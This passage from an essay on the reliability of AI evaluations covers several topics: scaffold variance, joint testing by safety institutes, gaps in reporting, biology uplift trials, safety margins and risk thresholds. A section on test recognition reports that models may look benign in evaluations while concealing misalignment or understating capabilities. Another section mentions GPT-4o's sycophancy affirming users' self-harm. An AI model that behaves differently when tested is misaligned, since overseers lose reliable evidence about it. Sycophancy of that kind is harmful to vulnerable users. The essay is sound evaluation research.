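where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R the remaining variation. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are nₜ and nₛ. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and R but leaves S/nₛ as it was. If S is as large as M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 however many tasks there are. More items helped in the earlier example because it left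 scaffolds out.

Most of the nine main benchmarks in the study had results from only two scaffolds, and the rest had three. Reliability for ranking the models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an infinite number of tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A company choosing a finished product can therefore trust such a leaderboard more than a researcher who wants to know which model is best can.

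Evaluators who want to rank models on varied tasks would do better to spread their effort across several benchmarks than to use only one. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 for nine benchmarks together and about 0.44 for one alone. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would achieve 0.71 for roughly $8,000, while the full set cost more than $47,000. These projections are uncertain because few scaffolds were available, and they assume that new tasks and scaffolds would resemble the old ones. They also apply only to rankings. Hardy and colleagues found the numerical scores substantially less reliable on every benchmark, which is a problem for any rule that requires action at a fixed score.

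### When several institutes run the same test

Metrologists send the same object to several laboratories to find errors that no single laboratory can see in its own results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) did something similar when the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first reported a score of 89.9%, 6.5 points below the American result. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean ones had used the same examples. After sharing code and logs, they traced the gap to how their software extracted the answer from the model's reply, and to limits on the reply's length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

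The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, had a different cause. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the Americans scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the British 73.3. The Americans had spent longer tuning the prompt and had told the model to reason before answering, so the institutes were measuring different things. The American and British error bars, 0.3 and 0.4 points, covered only chance variation within each institute's procedure. The difference between the two procedures changed the score by 9.4 points, more than twenty times as much.

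A second exercise covered safety across languages, and a third, published in January 2026, covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise's cybersecurity results for two anonymous models, E and F. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and then each varied different settings, so the tests measured sensitivity to those settings more than whether laboratories could reproduce one another's scores.

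On Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks, Model F's ten attempts at each task included both passes and failures for 57% of the tasks, and Model E's did for 49%. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, much as the example above suggests. Rewording the prompt lowered some average scores by five or six points, but neither prompts nor the removal of single tools had a statistically significant effect. Higher temperature significantly reduced one model's success. Seah and colleagues say it was Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says it was Model F.

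The exercise also exposed errors that repeated runs would not reveal. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. In separate tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the human graders.

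### What to publish and what to withhold

The institutes could explain the differences in 2024 because they had each other's code and logs. Outsiders seldom have even the basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on the model's output length, which partly caused the GSM8K discrepancy, was missing from 95.6%.

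The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as its purpose and known limitations. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained an average of 16.6%.

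These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Software gathered much of the data from leaderboards and existing databases, so it may have missed settings that evaluators published elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues also note that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so some omissions may be unavoidable. Finally, the 5% threshold does not account for chance, which can easily produce a difference of that size on a small benchmark.

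Canada's industry department, ISED, argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, they should report the 95% interval of 74–89%. Readers could then see that another model's score of 87 may not mean it is better.

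But ISED would have evaluators withhold some details from the public. Test questions about making weapons could help someone make one, and attackers could follow a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards. Evaluators can give such details to the developer or to trusted government institutes, and publicly describe how they built and checked the test.

Ordinary questions can also need protection, because published test items can end up in the training data of later models. ISED proposes keeping some items secret and comparing a model's scores on the secret and public items. A much higher score on the public items suggests a leak, although 50 secret items would be too few to detect a small one. The proportion to withhold is still debated, but ISED thinks it must be large, since developers can use the published items to generate similar training questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches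 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, withholds all its test data from model developers.

Secrecy makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers, working from the public benchmark, had found errors in the other 24. Some of the answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. Readers of an early version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper also caught a mistake in its consistency formula. A secret test needs the same scrutiny. ISED's proposal to share sensitive material among trusted institutes would let a second laboratory check the test items without making them public.

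## From a test result to a judgment of risk

Even if a test measures what it is meant to measure and every laboratory gets the same score from it, a regulator still has to judge how much harm the model could do. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured in each one and which claims the result supports. People often skip the second question. According to Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, they now take benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the proxy holds.

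### Two ways to measure help with virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions that experts wrote in technical language. A model has to select the correct options from a list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this work as evidence that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. The result supports a claim about the quality of a model's answers, but not about what happens when a beginner has to ask the questions, understand the answers and carry them out.

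An uplift study covers this, because it compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public such study in a biology laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so blocked requests do not explain the results.

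Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest on a task where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but it was just short of statistical significance.

Anyone who had seen only the benchmark would probably have expected AI to help more, as did the researchers, who had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. But the trial does not rule out that the models helped. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they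 pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further into the tasks and led at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and trial results. Benchmarks may miss what makes laboratory work hard for beginners, who cannot easily spot a wrong answer and have to learn physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Or the participants may not have used the models effectively. About 40% of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to compare.

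*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, gives some support to the first explanation. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On several benchmarks, beginners with AI came close to experts or beat them, although AI made no clear difference to long-form virology questions. This suggests that beginners can get useful answers from models but may lose much of the advantage when they try to apply those answers in the laboratory, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

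Neither result establishes how dangerous today's models are. Hong and colleagues warn against using theirs as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill with them keep improving. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and participants could use them, so the result cannot be attributed to any one version. According to the 2026 Consensus, several developers were reporting by July 2026 that their evaluations could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

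Researchers are still working out the methods for uplift studies. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties. They document solutions such as standard libraries of tasks, which would let researchers compare trials, and testing infrastructure with numbered versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines, drawing on fields with a longer history of trials, such as medicine and economics. The US government's guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a first public draft, published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February.

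### When a model recognises the test

Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model. To find out how a model itself tends to behave, evaluators put it in staged situations, and the results are valid only if it would behave the same way in real ones. Apollo Research could not assume this of Claude 4.6, so it declined to treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo Research (2026) has also warned that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look benign in an evaluation and behave differently after release.

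A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed. Suppose that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a test. If an evaluator initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, a pass reduces that estimate to about 2%. But if four in five unsafe models recognise the test and behave just as safe ones do, 80% of unsafe models pass, and a pass reduces the estimate only to about 9%. Repeating the test would not help much, because the models that recognise it would keep passing.

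A model that mentions being tested may not have changed its behaviour, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether it has. If it has, the score probably makes the model look safer than it is. The 2026 Consensus warns that models may understate harmful capabilities or conceal misalignment when they can tell they are being tested.

The research it proposes includes making tests harder to distinguish from real use and monitoring models for suspicious behaviour during tests. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including "white-box" access to their internal workings, which would give evaluators evidence besides visible behaviour. Until evaluators can use such methods to measure how much a model's recognition that it is being tested changes a result, they cannot give that result a reliable error bar.

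### Safety margins and hidden ability

Better measurement does allow smaller safety margins when it reduces random error. Suppose a developer must act if a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 50% or more, and must be 95% confident that any model it releases is below that. With a one-sided margin of 1.645 standard errors, the developer must act at a measured score of about 40% if the standard error is 6 percentage points, and at about 47% if it is 2 points.

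But suppose the testers' elicitation is weak and hides 10 points of the model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 56% will then score about 46%, and the more precise test is more likely to pass it wrongly, because the cruder test's wide margin happens to cover most of the hidden ability. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 16% chance of passing the cruder test and a 64% chance of passing the precise one.

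The developer can avoid this by making an explicit allowance, b, for ability that the test may have missed. The developer then acts at a score of 50 − b − 1.645u, where u is the standard error:

| Standard error | Allowance for hidden ability | Developer acts at |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | none | 40.1% |
| 2 points | none | 46.7% |
| 6 points | 10 points | 30.1% |
| 2 points | 10 points | 36.7% |
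| 2 points | 3 points | 43.7% |

Reducing the standard error from 6 points to 2 gains the developer 6.6 points, whatever the allowance, but takes about nine times as many independent test items. Reducing the allowance from 10 points to 3 gains slightly more. A company that wants to release more models may therefore benefit as much from better elicitation as from a much longer test. But it needs evidence that the smaller allowance is enough, which more runs of the same test do not provide.

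This evidence is hard to get because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. If one method gets a score of 46% from a model and another gets 51%, the first missed at least 5 points, and the testers still do not know how much an untried method would add.

Evaluators can raise the lower bound by giving the model tools or by testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make it refuse requests. Some also make small changes to the model's internal workings. The 2026 Consensus still concludes that established methods cannot provide high confidence about a model's worst-case risks. For now, evaluators set the allowance by judgement, and smaller margins are justified only where they can defend a limit on systematic error.

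Even unbiased testing can miss rare behaviour. If testers run n independent, realistic conversations and see no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean conversations, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, so a service that handles ten million conversations a day could still produce up to 10,000 harmful ones. The calculation also doesn't account for users who deliberately try to elicit harm.

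Evaluators can miss common behaviour too. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Data from real use can fill some of these gaps. The Consensus cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. This kind of monitoring works only after a model's release, so it is poorly suited to preventing harms that must not happen even once.

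### Where a threshold comes from

The 50% threshold in the example was arbitrary, and many real thresholds also lack a quantitative justification. Such a threshold can still serve as a warning to look more closely. But a developer who has to stop a release at 50% will reasonably ask why the limit is not 60%. The 2026 Consensus lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the problems that still need research.

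To justify a threshold with numbers, a regulator would have to connect the score to harm. A very simple model is

expected harm per year = A × p × r × H,

where A is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, p is each one's chance of success without AI, r is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. The regulator would decide how much harm is tolerable, work out the largest acceptable r, and find the test score that corresponds to it.

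The last step requires uplift studies of several models with different benchmark scores. The result of Hong and colleagues' trial cannot be matched to any one model's score, because participants could choose among models from three companies and switch between them. Many evaluations also have no human comparison, which NIST lists as an open problem in interpreting results.

The other terms may be even less certain. Suppose A and H could each be ten times higher or lower than their best estimates, r could be twice or half its best estimate, and p is known. If these errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the estimate of harm is uncertain by a factor of about 28 in either direction. A perfect measurement of r would reduce that factor to about 26.

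Better measurement helps much more when the regulator compares two models. If A, p and H are the same for both, they cancel out, and the ratio of the risks is the ratio of the two values of r. A threshold such as "no more help than last year's model" therefore makes better use of a precise test than a threshold stated in expected deaths. It still relies on the assumptions that last year's model was acceptable and that making attacks easier does not lead more people to attempt them.

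Insurers can often estimate the terms of such a formula from past claims, but there are no past claims for an attack or failure that has never happened. The averages can also mislead when many losses have one cause. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, can expect about 100 claims, give or take 10. If instead a single fault with a 1% chance of occurring each year would trigger every policy at once, the expected number is still 100, but the insurer will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. Widely used AI models resemble the second case, since a fault in one model could affect the millions of people who depend on it.

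For harms with no historical record, the Consensus points to the structured methods that engineers use in nuclear safety and flight control. It also discusses safety cases, in which a developer models the risks, states the assumptions and argues that the system is safe. These methods still rely on guesses, but they make it easier to see which numbers are guesses. The Consensus calls the assessment of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

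### Is measurement the bottleneck?

Some critics think all this effort is aimed at the wrong problem. The 2026 Consensus itself supports them, reporting that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. It concludes that better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable if they don't. For example, researchers could perfectly measure a model's ability to make sexual abuse imagery and still not prevent any from being made. The Consensus describes the science in this area as comparatively mature, but common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are missing.

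Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, makes a broader version of the objection. According to the summary in the community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and no meaningful regulation yet stops a model because of an evaluation. The European Union requires developers to assess risk, but that is weaker than requiring them to stop. The summary adds that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access and timing, and often share a culture and staff with them.

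The usual reply is that a duty to stop would itself need trustworthy evidence. For example, a law might ban the release of any model scoring 50% or more. If the company's test gave 44%, the government's gave 53% and nobody could show which procedure was right, the law would be hard to enforce. ISED calls good reporting of evaluations a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* suggests that reliable evaluations could lead to faster and more confident policy decisions. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a research plan for measuring AI agents is critical to evidence-based governance.

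This reply became more pressing in September 2026, when, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies promised to let outsiders see how they train, test and deploy models, much as an employee could. The companies could grant that access without any advance in measurement. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers whether such access produces anything useful.

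AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms for this access. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on what they find. Companies should bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. These incentive rules also protect the measurement, because an evaluator who earns more for a reassuring result is a source of systematic error.

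Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. This would give each measurement a clear purpose. Apollo also concedes much of the critics' point, warning that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Better evidence can also come too late. The Consensus describes a dilemma over emerging risks, in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk altogether. A developer that would rather not act can always ask for a more precise test. Regulators can limit this delay by deciding in advance what developers must do when a test is inconclusive.

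The value of better measurement therefore depends on the danger. Another benchmark would add little where companies know how to prevent a harm but have not done so, as with much sexual abuse imagery. Better measurement would help more with biological weapons, where developers who cannot rule out a high risk do not know how large it is, and neither do the regulators who would have to decide whether to stop them.
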